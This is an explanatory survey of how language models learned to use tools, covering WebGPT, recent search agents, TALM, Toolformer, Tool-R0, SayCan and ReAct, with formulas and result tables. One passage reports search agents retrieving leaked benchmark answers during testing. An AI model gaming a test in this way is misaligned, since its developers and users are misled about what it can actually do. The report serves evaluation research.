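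WebGPT also tended to accept the assumptions in a question. Nakano and colleagues wrote 60 questions, with a skeptical, a neutral and an affirming one for each of 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions. Affirming questions, such as "Why did the government fake the moon landing?", led to inaccurate answers more often than the others. This evidence is only suggestive because there were so few questions, and the models still refuted the false beliefs more often than they affirmed them.

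References make users less likely to suspect errors like these. OpenAI warned that people often see an "air of authority" in answers with citations, and Nakano and colleagues feared that users would rely too much on WebGPT. References make answers easier to check, but only for readers who open them. The researchers also thought that live access to the web posed very low risks with WebGPT but potentially serious ones with more capable models.

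### Search agents in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's deep research, a feature of ChatGPT since February 2025, spends 5 to 30 minutes browsing for a report. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the model learned to search, click and scroll through reinforcement learning, the method that had helped WebGPT less. A reasoning model scored each response against a known correct answer or, for open-ended tasks, a rubric (a list of criteria for a good response), whereas WebGPT's scores had come from a model of human preferences.

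Smaller research groups use similar rewards. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards an agent for matching the correct answer exactly and adds a bonus of 0.1 if the final answer is in the right format. *Boosting Deepresearch and LongContext Ability with Self-Generated Deepresearch Rollouts Traces* (2026) uses another language model to decide whether the answer matches. An agent has little to gain from persuasive references under either scheme.

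The command list has become shorter. A prompt printed in *TSRL* (2026) offers only two tools, one to search and one to open a page. The second takes an address and a description of the information wanted, and returns the relevant content, so the agent doesn't need to scroll. The model must also write down its thoughts first, which WebGPT's format did not provide for.

This kind of training needs many questions that are hard to research but have one short answer. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su et al., 2026) generates them with language models. One agent looks for an obscure but well-documented target, such as an archive entry or an episode of a series. Another writes clues that each fit many candidates but together fit only the target. It then replaces names in the clues with descriptions that also have to be researched. If a test agent solves the question in a few steps, a repair agent makes it harder.

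Pang and colleagues then trained a model with 9 billion weights in two stages. They fine-tuned it on synthetic trajectories, which amounts to behavior cloning without human demonstrators, and continued with reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each stage:

| Test | Original model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
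| BrowseComp | 18.3 | 55.5 | 61.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 32.1 | 59.5 | 64.0 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 36.0 | 44.0 | 50.0 |
| GAIA (text only) | 60.2 | 63.1 | 75.7 |
| Seal-0 | 28.8 | 34.2 | 50.0 |

Imitation still accounted for most of the gain on BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, presumably because the synthetic questions resemble those in the test. Reinforcement learning produced most of the gain on GAIA, which has more varied tasks, and on Seal-0, where search results are noisy.

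Agents still use written summaries because a single attempt can now involve hundreds of tool calls, which would overflow even a long context. WebGPT's harness wrote a new summary after every action. In Glasseek, the model keeps the full record in its context until the record reaches a set length, then writes a summary itself and continues from there. Reinforcement learning without such summaries lowered the BrowseComp score from 55.5% to 47.0%.

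Summaries create a problem for training, because they cut one attempt into several parts that share a single final reward. If training averages over each part separately, a token in a short part counts for more than one in a long part. Pang and colleagues therefore multiply the reward signal for each part by its share of the attempt's total length. For a part of length L_k in an attempt of length L, each token then has the weight

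(1 / L_k) × (L_k / L) = 1 / L

which is the same throughout the attempt. With this method the BrowseComp score rose to 61.6%, against 55.0% for reinforcement learning with summaries alone.

Making many attempts also remains useful. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) reports a score of 67.4% on the GAIA benchmark with a single try and 72.6% with a consensus of 64 tries. Choosing the most common answer requires no reward model, but it works only for short answers that a program can compare.

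Agents with web access can also find a test's answers online. WebGPT's harness blocked pages that shared ten consecutive words with the question, and OpenAI blocked several websites when it tested deep research because the GAIA answers had leaked widely. Pang and colleagues measured the effect for several recent agents. One agent, Agents-A1, tried to open material related to the test in 11.2% of its attempts, and blocking such material lowered its BrowseComp score from 63.4% to 58.3%.

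A reward for correct answers doesn't depend on how the agent found them. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that one model, MiniMax M2.5, correctly answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions in at least one of four tries without tools. For every model whose searches the researchers traced, more than half of the queries started from the model's own guesses instead of something it had read. The researchers also ran agents on BrowseComp-Plus, which *CAFE* (2026) describes as a version that replaces live search with a fixed set of documents. When they removed every document that supported the right answer, MiniMax M2.5 fell to 8.0%, far below its score without tools. Some of the remaining documents were chosen to mislead, which may explain part of the drop, but a careful researcher would still have kept a good guess in mind.

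To test search separately from memory, the same researchers had people write 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about as much effort for both tests. The drop varied more in figures that Pang and colleagues later compiled. Their own agent's score fell by 30 points, but the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell by only eight, from 59.2% to 51.0%.

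Long reports have no single correct answer, so the choice of sources matters more. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains an agent with rubrics that change with the model and draw on retrieved documents, which gives the grader some evidence that the agent didn't select. At its launch, OpenAI's deep research still had trouble distinguishing authoritative information from rumors and often failed to convey its uncertainty. Since February 2026, users have been able to restrict its searches to websites they trust.

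## TALM and Toolformer: models that learn when to call a tool

WebGPT and LaMDA both learned to use tools from data that people produced by hand. Producing the data for WebGPT's browser alone took thousands of hours, and a developer who wanted to add a calendar or a currency converter would have had to collect new data.

Besides being expensive, human examples of tool use reflect what people don't know. A crowdworker might search for the capital of Burkina Faso, which is probably stored in a large model's weights, but add 478 and 356 without a calculator, although GPT-3 got one in five three-digit sums wrong. The Meta researchers who built Toolformer warned that "what humans find useful may be different from what a model finds useful".

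Toolformer and Google's TALM both have the model produce its own examples of tool calls, then automatically select the good ones. TALM keeps calls that lead to an answer already known to be correct, while Toolformer keeps calls whose results make the next few words of an ordinary text easier to predict.

### TALM: keeping the calls that led to the right answer

Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel (2022), in *TALM*, short for "Tool Augmented Language Models", wrote the whole exchange with a tool as one line of text. A weather question in their format looks like this (the city and figures are invented):

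`how warm is it in Turin today? |weather lookup region=Turin |result high temp: 24c |output 24C`

The harness runs the tool when the model writes the delimiter `|result`, and the model's answer follows `|output`.

The training loop starts with a small set of demonstrations and a much larger set of questions with known answers but no tool calls:

1. Fine-tune the model on the demonstrations.
2. For each question in the larger set, have the model write up to 600 attempts, with enough randomness that they differ.
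3. Run the call in each attempt and let the model answer from the result.
4. Add every attempt whose answer matches the known one, within a set tolerance, to the demonstrations.
5. Go back to step 1 with the larger set of demonstrations.

Suppose the question is when brewers add hops, and the known answer is "the boiling process". The model might search for "hops", "beer" and "brewing process". Only a query that brings up a helpful passage is likely to lead to the right answer, so good queries accumulate without anyone labeling them. Parisi and colleagues call this "self-play", although the model has no opponent and interacts only with the tool.

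The TALM paper tested its method on T5 models with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion weights. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries that RAG's developers also used, TALM started from 150 demonstrations and went through two rounds of the loop. The smallest TALM then scored higher than the largest model without tools, which had about 14 times as many weights.

The search task was unusually easy, though, because Parisi and colleagues built the search index from the Wikipedia passages that Natural Questions supplies, which contain the answer to each question. The index therefore held every answer and left out nearly all the rest of Wikipedia. RAG, by contrast, had to search 21 million passages. The result is good evidence that a small model with the right documents can beat a larger one that relies on memory, but weaker evidence about how well a model can search the web.

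On MathQA, a collection of about 30,000 word problems, the tool was a program that evaluates formulas. TALM started from about 2,000 problems with valid formulas and clearly outperformed models of the same size without tools. Parisi and colleagues give an example with larger numbers than the training data usually contained. Asked how long a car going 535 miles per hour takes to travel 2,450 miles, the model without tools answered 8.5 hours, and TALM correctly answered 4.58. On both tests, and for all three model sizes, one round of the loop improved scores greatly over the demonstrations alone, and scores kept rising over three rounds.

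### Why the loop is a form of reinforcement learning

Parisi and colleagues describe their loop as a special case of policy-gradient reinforcement learning. In this family of methods, training adjusts the weights in proportion to

average over attempts of Σ A × ∇ log p(token)

The sum runs over the tokens the model wrote. The term ∇ log p(token) is the direction to move the weights to make that token more probable, and A, the advantage, measures how good the attempt was. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) notes that when the only reward comes at the end, the simplest version of the method uses that reward as A for every token.

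If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, wrong attempts drop out of the sum. Right attempts contribute ∇ log p for each of their tokens, as they would in ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on only the right attempts therefore amounts to a policy gradient with this reward. TALM is a loose version of this, because its training set also keeps attempts by earlier versions of the model. The tool's output isn't a training target, so the model learns to write queries and answers but not to imitate search results.

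GRPO, a common current method, compares a group of attempts at the same problem. It calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. TALM would give them weights of 1 and 0 instead, so its training reinforces successes but doesn't push the model away from failures.

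A reward for the final answer doesn't separate useful calls from superfluous ones. If the model would have answered correctly anyway, a pointless search still goes into the training set. Every TALM training sequence also contains a call, so the model learns what to ask the tool but gets no examples of answering without it. The loop also needs questions with known answers, which most text doesn't provide.

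### Toolformer: judging a call by the text that follows

*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for known answers by using next-token prediction, the task language models are first trained on. Any web page can serve as training material because its text shows what comes next.

Toolformer started with GPT-J, an openly available model with 6.7 billion weights, and gave it five tools: a calculator for the four basic operations, a keyword search over Wikipedia, a calendar, a translator into English, and Atlas, a question-answering language model with access to documents. For each tool, the researchers wrote a prompt containing a few example texts with calls already inserted. In one example, the question "Where was Joe Biden born?" is inserted before "Scranton" in the sentence "Joe Biden was born in Scranton, Pennsylvania".

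The harness then shows GPT-J this prompt and a new web text, and computes how likely the model is to start a call at each position. It keeps the positions where this probability exceeds 5%, up to the five most likely, and has the model write up to five calls at each. For the calculator and the translator, the researchers had narrowed the web texts to a small subset where a call was likely to help. Because this left fewer texts, they dropped the 5% minimum for these two tools and allowed up to 20 positions with up to ten calls at each. The harness runs all of these calls and collects the results.

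Most of the calls are useless, so the next step is a filter. It compares how well GPT-J predicts the next five tokens with and without the call. Let x₀ be the token right after the call's position, x₁ the one after that, and so on. The loss is

L = −[1 × log p(x₀) + 0.8 × log p(x₁) + 0.6 × log p(x₂) + 0.4 × log p(x₃) + 0.2 × log p(x₄)] / 3

The factors add up to 3, so dividing by 3 gives a weighted average. They shrink because a call should come right before the point where its result is needed. The harness computes L three times: with no call, with the call but without its result, and with both. The call's score is

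score = min(L without call, L with call but no result) − L with call and result

A call stays in the text only if its score is at least 1.0, or 0.5 for the calculator and translator.

Toolformer compares each call with the same call without its result, so that a call counts as useful only if the result itself adds information. The comparison is needed because GPT-J is given the whole text when it writes the calls, including the words that come after them. It could write the question "Is Pittsburgh called the Steel City?", which would make "Steel City" easier to predict whatever the tool returned.

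While computing the loss L, the harness puts the call in front of the whole text rather than at its eventual position. GPT-J had not been trained on text with calls in the middle of a sentence, so the interruption itself would have made its predictions worse.

### A worked example

The final version of *Toolformer* illustrates the filter with the sentence "Pittsburgh is also known as the Steel City", placing a call right after "as". The call sends the question "What other name is Pittsburgh known by?" to the question-answering system, which returns "Steel City". The example below assumes the text continues with "because of". It uses the paper's factors, already divided by 3, and invented probabilities.

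| Next token | Factor | No call | Call without result | Call with result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | 0.333 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Steel | 0.267 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| City | 0.200 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| because | 0.133 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| of | 0.067 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weighted loss L | | 2.17 | 1.94 | 0.81 |

Without a call, "Steel" has a loss of −log 0.01 = 4.61, which contributes 4.61 × 0.267 = 1.23 to the total of 2.17. With the call and its result, it contributes only 0.06, and the total is 0.81. The question alone reduces the total slightly, to 1.94, because it indicates that a nickname is coming. The score uses the lower of the two totals without the result, so it is 1.94 − 0.81 = 1.13, and the call stays.

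Another call in the same illustration uses the question "Which country is Pittsburgh in?" and returns "United States". The answer is correct, but if it leaves every probability the same as without a call, L is still 2.17. The score then can't be above zero, so the filter removes the call.

A threshold of 1.0 is strict. If a call improves the prediction of only the first token, that token's probability has to rise by a factor of e³, or about 20, which is impossible if the model already gave it a probability above about 5%. If all five tokens benefit equally, each has to become 2.7 times as likely. The surviving calls are therefore mostly ones that supply information GPT-J could not already predict well. A human demonstrator would have had to guess what that information was.

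### Calls that scored well and badly

Schick and colleagues list a number of calls with their scores. The last column in this selection follows from the thresholds for each tool.

| Text | Call and result | Score | Kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A notice of opening hours on "Friday, March 10" | `Calendar()` → Thursday, March 9, 2017 | 2.11 | yes |
| The length of the Nile | `QA(What is the approximate length of the Nile?)` → 6,853 km | 2.08 | yes |
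| Venus at 735 K instead of 499 K, "1.47 times hotter" | `Calculator(735 / 499)` → 1.47 | 1.59 | yes |
| The slogan "Catch this fast train to success!" | `WikiSearch(Fast train success)` → an article about a 1971 single | 0.92 | no |
| A Portuguese heading about schools in Jersey | `MT(Os Melhores Escolas em Jersey)` → The Best Schools in Jersey | 0.70 | yes |
| "85 patients (23%)" | `Calculator(85 / 23)` → 3.70 | −0.02 | no |
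| "The last time I was with him" | `QA(Who was last time I was with?)` → The Last Time | −1.23 | no |

The calculation 735/499 is a typical success because the text goes on to state the quotient, which GPT-J could hardly have guessed. Dividing 85 patients by 23% looks plausible but yields a meaningless number, so that call's score is close to zero.

The search for "Fast train success" returned an article about a song by the Canadian band April Wine. The song has nothing to do with a marketing slogan, yet the article made the following words easier to predict. It scored higher than the good translation below it and only narrowly missed the threshold for searches, so other irrelevant results presumably passed. Schick and colleagues note that a little of this noise may help, because it discourages the trained model from relying on every result it gets.

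The harness inserts the surviving calls and their results into the original web texts, and the researchers then fine-tune GPT-J on them in the ordinary way. They also train a comparison model on the same texts without the calls. With its calls switched off, Toolformer predicts ordinary text as well as the comparison model does, so learning to write calls did not reduce its general ability. After training, the harness runs a tool whenever the model writes the arrow that precedes a result.

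### Results

Schick and colleagues tested Toolformer without worked examples in the prompt, so nothing showed it which tool to use. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, including results for Toolformer with tool calls disabled.

| Test | Main tool | GPT-J | Toolformer, calls off | Toolformer | GPT-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASDiv (math word problems) | calculator | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
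| T-REx (missing facts) | question answering | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | Wikipedia search | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |
| Dateset (questions about dates) | calendar | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |

GPT-3 has about 25 times as many weights as Toolformer but scored lower on three of these four tests. The comparison somewhat favors Toolformer, though. It used the original GPT-3, which wasn't fine-tuned to follow instructions, and earlier work had got much better results from large models by putting worked examples in the prompt. On T-REx, Toolformer could also query a second language model, and it relied on that model for 98% of its answers.

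The ASDiv score rose by seven points even with tool calls switched off. Schick and colleagues suspect that training on thousands of calculations with correct results improved the model's own arithmetic. Calling the calculator added the other 26 points.

Toolformer's gains depended heavily on the tool. On TriviaQA, search added only two points, although the model used it for nearly every question. The search engine matched keywords and often returned pages that didn't fit the query, and Toolformer couldn't try another query or open a second result. WebGPT, which could do both, had improved GPT-3's score on the same test far more. The translator also helped little overall. It improved Toolformer's answers in all six languages tested, but fine-tuning on web text had weakened the model in several of them, and in German and Arabic it still scored below the original GPT-J.

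Stronger models soon made these tools less useful. For the final version of the paper, Schick and colleagues applied the method to Meta's LLaMA, a newer model of about the same size, and found that weak tools such as the Wikipedia search no longer helped. Without any tools, LLaMA scored 41.0% on ASDiv, slightly more than Toolformer with its calculator. After training, it scored 60.2% on TriviaQA with tool calls disabled and 57.8% with them enabled, because irrelevant passages made its answers worse. The question-answering system still helped, raising the T-REx score from 41.8% to 55.5%. Whether a tool is worth calling therefore depends on what the model can do alone, and training data that one model has filtered for itself may be a poor fit for a better model.

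### How large the model has to be

Schick and colleagues also trained four smaller models, from 124 million to 1.6 billion weights, with three of the tools. Models below about 775 million weights did roughly as well with tools as without, except with Wikipedia search, perhaps because it is the easiest tool to use. Larger models got better both at answering alone and at using tools, so the gap between their results with and without tools did not close.

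However, the 775 million threshold depends on the training method. TALM with 220 million weights used a search tool well, but it had been fine-tuned for that single task and format. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion weights to search during its reasoning. The share of exactly correct answers, averaged over seven tests, rose from 9% to between 27% and 31%, although six of the tests were not used in training. The threshold probably reflects how hard it is for a small model to learn to use several tools from scattered examples in web text.

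### How much of the calling was forced

A model normally writes the most likely token at each step. Under that rule, Toolformer would open a call only when opening one was the single most likely continuation, and this turned out to be rare on some tests. Schick and colleagues therefore had the harness start a call whenever the opening marker was among the ten most likely tokens. All the results above, except those with calls switched off, use this setting. They also report scores for stricter ones, where k is the number of top tokens considered:

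| k | T-REx: share with a call | T-REx: score | WebQuestions: share with a call | WebQuestions: score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (calls off) | 0% | 34.9 | 0% | 18.9 |
| 1 (normal) | 40.3% | 47.8 | 8.5% | 19.3 |
| 3 | 82.8% | 52.9 | 99.3% | 26.3 |
| 10 | 98.1% | 53.5 | 100% | 26.3 |

At k = 1, the model does to some extent call the tool on the questions it is less able to answer alone. On T-REx, it answered 44.3% of the questions correctly where it made no call. With calls switched off, it got 34.9% of all the questions right, which implies that it would have got only about 21% right on the questions where it did call. With the tool, it got 53% of those right.

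At k = 10, Toolformer loses this selectivity and calls a tool for almost every question, much as a RAG system does by rule. Calling more often raised scores on these tests, which the researchers had chosen because a tool was likely to help, so the higher scores are weak evidence that the model had learned when to call. In ordinary conversation, most messages need no tool, and forcing calls this way would waste a lot of computation.

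The model still had to write the query and, in principle, choose the tool. The researchers limited that choice by blocking Wikipedia search on T-REx and the question-answering system on the trivia tests, where these tools would have made the task too easy.

### What Toolformer could not learn

The researchers limited Toolformer to one call per input so that it wouldn't keep calling tools without ever answering. Raising the limit wouldn't have helped much, because each call in the training data was sampled independently and no example passed the result of one tool to another. For example, completing "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" correctly requires getting the current date and then looking up his team on that date. On a test of such statements, Toolformer used the calendar in 0.2% of cases.

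The method is also inefficient. More than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls, even though the researchers had first selected texts with several numbers in them. The threshold of 0.5 left 3,680 examples, and a threshold of 1.0 would have left only 994. Web pages seldom state the result of a calculation right after its inputs. Schick and colleagues suggest repeating the procedure with the improved model, as TALM does. They also found that small changes in wording could determine whether the trained model made a call. In addition, the score ignores how much computation a call requires.

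A less obvious limit is that the filter checks tool results against old text. If a page from 2015 gives a city's population as 8.4 million and the tool returns the current figure of 8.8 million, the result makes the page harder to predict and the filter removes the call. This problem was extreme for the calendar, so Toolformer had it return the date each page was written, taken from the page's web address. Only about 18% of the pages had a usable date. The filter also can't evaluate a call whose purpose is to do something, such as sending a message, because a successful action may not make any text easier to predict.

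### Self-training in 2025 and 2026

Much of the work that followed took examples from a stronger model instead. Companies rarely publish the text they train on, so researchers often had ChatGPT write tool calls and fine-tuned smaller models on those, according to Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*. Luo and colleagues themselves went back to something close to TALM's loop, without the 150 demonstrations. They gave Llama 3, a Meta chat model with 8 billion weights, written descriptions of a calculator, a Wikipedia search and a translator, let it answer questions from two sets, and kept the attempts with correct answers. After one round of fine-tuning, the percentages of correct answers were:

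| Test | No tools | Tools, before training | Tools, after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 31.6 | 33.1 | 35.3 |
| TriviaQA | 77.5 | 75.0 | 78.9 |
| NQ-Open (search queries) | 41.1 | 38.3 | 40.6 |
| GSM8K (math problems) | 63.2 | 58.4 | 61.3 |

Before training, access to tools lowered the model's scores on every test except PopQA, which covers obscure facts. Training recovered most of the loss, but PopQA was the only test where the trained model did clearly better with tools than without. On the other tests, it could already answer most questions from memory or do the arithmetic unaided.

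When Luo and colleagues kept only the correct attempts that included a call, the share of GSM8K problems with a call rose from 7% to 75%, and accuracy fell from 64% to 49%. TALM's training data has the same weakness. If every example contains a call, the model learns to call whether or not it needs to. Mixing in correct attempts without calls raised accuracy again and lowered the calling rate below its original level.

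Luo and colleagues also trained the model to prefer a correct attempt with tools over a wrong one without them, a comparison similar to Toolformer's filter. On most tests, the trained model did slightly worse than the untrained model with tools, so a sensible selection rule does not guarantee success.

Some recent reinforcement learning methods use a score similar to Toolformer's as a reward during training, whereas Toolformer used its score to filter data beforehand. *A²TGPO* (2026) rewards each tool call according to how much its result raises the probability that the model assigns to the known correct answer, so a search that finds the decisive document is rewarded even if the attempt fails later. *InfoPO* (2026) compares the model's next action with and without the feedback it received, much as Toolformer compares a call that includes its result with one that doesn't. The survey *From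 Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) notes that such rewards need a reliable estimate, at every step, of how likely the task is to succeed, which many tasks don't provide.

*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) does without existing questions as well. It uses two copies of the same small model, a Generator and a Solver. The Generator writes a user's request, a list of available tools and the correct call. The Solver must produce that call from the request and the tools. The Generator earns a reward for tasks of the right difficulty, measured by having the Solver try each task eight times. The reward is highest if between a quarter and three quarters of the tries succeed, and falls off gradually on either side. A task that the Solver never gets right earns no difficulty reward, since it is probably faulty.

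The Solver gets partial credit: 20% for the right tool, 30% for the right argument names and 50% for the right values, minus a deduction for unnecessary calls. As the Solver improves, the Generator has to write harder tasks to keep its reward. Early tasks were single sentences with one tool. By the third round, a request could be for a flight and a hotel with matching dates, which takes two coordinated calls.

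After three rounds, a model with 1.5 billion weights had raised its average score on five tests of tool calling from 24.85% to 47.84%. A model with 0.5 billion weights doubled its score to about 31%, and one with 3 billion gained less than five points. The 1.5-billion model scored six points lower when the Generator was frozen and 17 points lower when one set of weights was used for both roles. The smaller models stopped improving after about three rounds, while the largest was still improving after five.

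Acikgoz and colleagues conclude that self-generated tasks can train a model better than curated ones, because the best of four existing datasets brought the same 1.5-billion-parameter model to only 46.06%. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the five scores they list for Tool-R0 average 47.3%, not 47.84%. That leaves a lead of little more than one point, which comes entirely from one test, SealTool. On each of the other four tests, at least one curated dataset gave a better result.

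"Zero data" also needs qualifying, since both copies start from a model already trained to follow instructions. The tools in Tool-R0 exist only as descriptions, so no call is ever run. A call counts as correct if it matches the one the Generator wrote, and the five tests likewise compare the form of the call with a reference. In TALM and Toolformer, whether a call was kept depended on the result of actually running it. Tool-R0 teaches the narrower skill of filling in calls accurately.

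Other self-training projects keep a real tool, but they struggle to find trustworthy answers to the questions their models write. Acikgoz and colleagues mention Agent0, in which a model practises math problems using Python. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), Agent0 treats the answer that most of the model's attempts agree on as correct, so a mistake the model makes consistently would count as correct too. Search Self-Play, which trains search agents, gives the model a list of answers and has it search for evidence and write a question that leads to each one. *SearchMaster* (2026) objects that this ties the questions to the list. It also criticizes Dr. Zero, which lets the model write questions freely and rewards difficulty, on the grounds that a question with a low success rate may still require only one shallow lookup.

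As in Tool-R0, the question writer has to keep learning. *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* (2026) reports that a fixed question writer brought limited gains and made the search agent worse on some multi-step tests. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) extends this setup to long tasks by dividing them into subtasks that a program can check. The agent gets a reward for each subtask it completes, and the task writer gets no reward for tasks whose completion can't be verified.

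## ReAct: alternating reasoning and action

Toolformer's training examples never passed the result of one tool to another, and WebGPT's harness treated any text other than a command as a wasted step. In a task with many steps, a model has to choose each action based on earlier results, which can take some reasoning. ReAct, a prompting method from October 2022 named after "reasoning" and "acting", lets a language model write its reasoning and its actions in the same text. Two robotics projects had solved parts of the problem earlier that year.

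### Language models that choose a robot's actions

A language model asked for help with a spilled drink may well suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is useless to a robot that can't operate one. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, had the model choose only among things the robot could do. Their system, SayCan, used Google's PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, to direct a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen.

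The robot has a fixed list of skills that it learned beforehand, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". SayCan gives every skill a score:

score = p(description | instruction, steps so far) × p(success | current situation)

The language model supplies p(description), the probability of a skill's description as the next line of a plan. A separate network estimates p(success), the probability that the skill will work. It was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when a skill worked and 0 when it didn't. As an invented example, suppose the model gives "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3. If no sponge is in view, picking one up might succeed with probability 0.05 and looking for one with probability 0.9. Multiplying the probabilities gives scores of 0.025 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. The harness adds this step to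 the text and scores all the skills again, until "done" gets the highest score.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. It chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of them, and the robot carried out 74% successfully. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the success estimates, only 67% of the plans were correct. The same robot succeeded more often with a better language model, carrying out 74% of the instructions in the mock kitchen with PaLM and 61% with FLAN, a smaller model.

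SayCan had trouble with negation, as in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple". The researchers found that it helped to have the model write a sentence of explanation before scoring the skills. When asked for a fruit-flavored drink without caffeine, the model wrote that it would bring the lime soda, and planned accordingly. The paper shows only a few successful examples, but in them the model already reasons before it acts.

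Another weakness was that SayCan's text listed the steps the robot had attempted but not whether they had worked. If the robot failed to grasp a can, the language model continued the plan as though it had the can, and only the success estimates could reflect the failure. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia et al., 2022) added this information to the text. After each step, the harness inserted a report on whether the skill had succeeded, and in some versions a list of visible objects or a person's answer to the model's question. In one run, the robot couldn't lift a purple block. Once the text included a hint that the block was too heavy, the model proposed finding a lighter one.

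Over 120 runs in the kitchen, SayCan completed 30.8% of the tasks. Adding success reports raised this to 48.7%, and adding object lists as well raised it to 60.4%. The gap was widest when the researchers deliberately made skills fail. In those runs, SayCan never completed the tasks that combined driving and handling objects, while the version with both kinds of feedback succeeded 75% of the time. However, a person supplied the object lists in the kitchen, so the 60.4% depends on better object recognition than the robot had. Huang and colleagues also found that the model sometimes ignored feedback and proposed using objects that weren't there.

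### Thoughts as actions

Inner Monologue gave the model reports about its surroundings but little room for reasoning of its own. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, made reasoning one of the things a model can do at any step. Their definition starts from an ordinary agent. At step t, the agent has the context

c_t = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_t)

where each o is an observation and each a an action. It chooses its next action from a set A, such as the commands of a browser. ReAct enlarges this set to

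Â = A ∪ L

where L contains every possible piece of text. A thought is an element of L. If the model writes an action from A, the harness runs it and adds an observation to the context. If the model writes a thought, nothing happens in the environment, and the context simply becomes

c_{t+1} = (c_t, thought)

A thought therefore changes the context but not the environment. It can affect the outcome only by changing how likely later actions are, much as a chain of thought affects a final answer.

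Yao and colleagues didn't train PaLM to do this. They used few-shot prompting, with examples that people had written by carrying out a task and typing their thoughts along the way. Six examples were enough for HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require at least two Wikipedia passages, and three for Fever, a set of claims to mark as supported, refuted or undecidable from Wikipedia. More examples didn't improve the results. For both tests, the model had three commands:

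- `search[entity]` returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia article with that title, or five similar titles if there is none.
- `lookup[string]` returns the next sentence in the article that contains the string, like the search function of a browser.
- `finish[answer]` ends the task with that answer.

These commands are much weaker than a good search engine. The researchers wanted the model to find information by reasoning about what to look up, as a person would on the website.

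One of the handwritten examples concerns a song about Milhouse, a character in *The Simpsons*, and asks whom its creator, Matt Groening, named him after. In shortened form it runs:

| Thought | Action | Observation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The song doesn't matter. I only need to find out who Milhouse is named after. | `search[Milhouse]` | Milhouse is a recurring character in the series, created by Matt Groening. |
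| This doesn't give the origin of the name, so I could look for "named after". | `lookup[named after]` | His name comes from President Richard Nixon, whose middle name was Milhous. |
| The answer is Richard Nixon. | `finish[Richard Nixon]` | |

For a new question, PaLM continues the text in this format, and the harness fills in the observations. On HotpotQA and Fever, a thought comes before every action. In games and online shopping, which can take dozens of actions, the examples contain only occasional thoughts, and the model determines when to write one.

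### Results on questions and claims

Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with prompts made from the same examples with parts removed. The "actions only" prompt had no thoughts, the chain-of-thought prompt had no actions or observations, and the direct prompt had only questions and answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. On HotpotQA, an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

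| Method | HotpotQA | Fever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain of thought, majority of 21 attempts | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Majority vote first, then ReAct if there is no clear majority | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| ReAct first, then majority vote if ReAct finds no answer | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Best system trained for the task | 67.5 | 89.5 |

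Adding thoughts to actions raised scores on both tests by about two points. Access to Wikipedia helped on only one of them. ReAct beat chain of thought by 4.6 points on Fever, where a true and a false claim may differ in a single detail. On HotpotQA, it scored two points lower than chain of thought and slightly lower than direct answers given without reasoning or tools.

The best HotpotQA score, 35.1%, came from running ReAct for up to seven steps and, if it had not finished, taking a majority vote among 21 chains of thought. The vote alone scored 33.4%, so adding ReAct gained less than two points. On Fever, it gained about four. Combinations of ReAct and voting also matched the 21-attempt vote with only three to five chains of thought. All the prompting methods scored far below systems trained specifically for these tests.

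### Fewer invented facts and more loops

To find out why ReAct did no better on HotpotQA, the researchers read 200 attempts, half by ReAct and half by chain of thought, divided equally between right and wrong answers. They sorted the wrong ones by cause:

| Cause of failure | Chain of thought | ReAct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented facts or reasoning | 56% | 0% |
| Reasoning error | 16% | 47% |
| Search found nothing useful | – | 23% |
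| Right answer in the wrong form | 28% | 29% |

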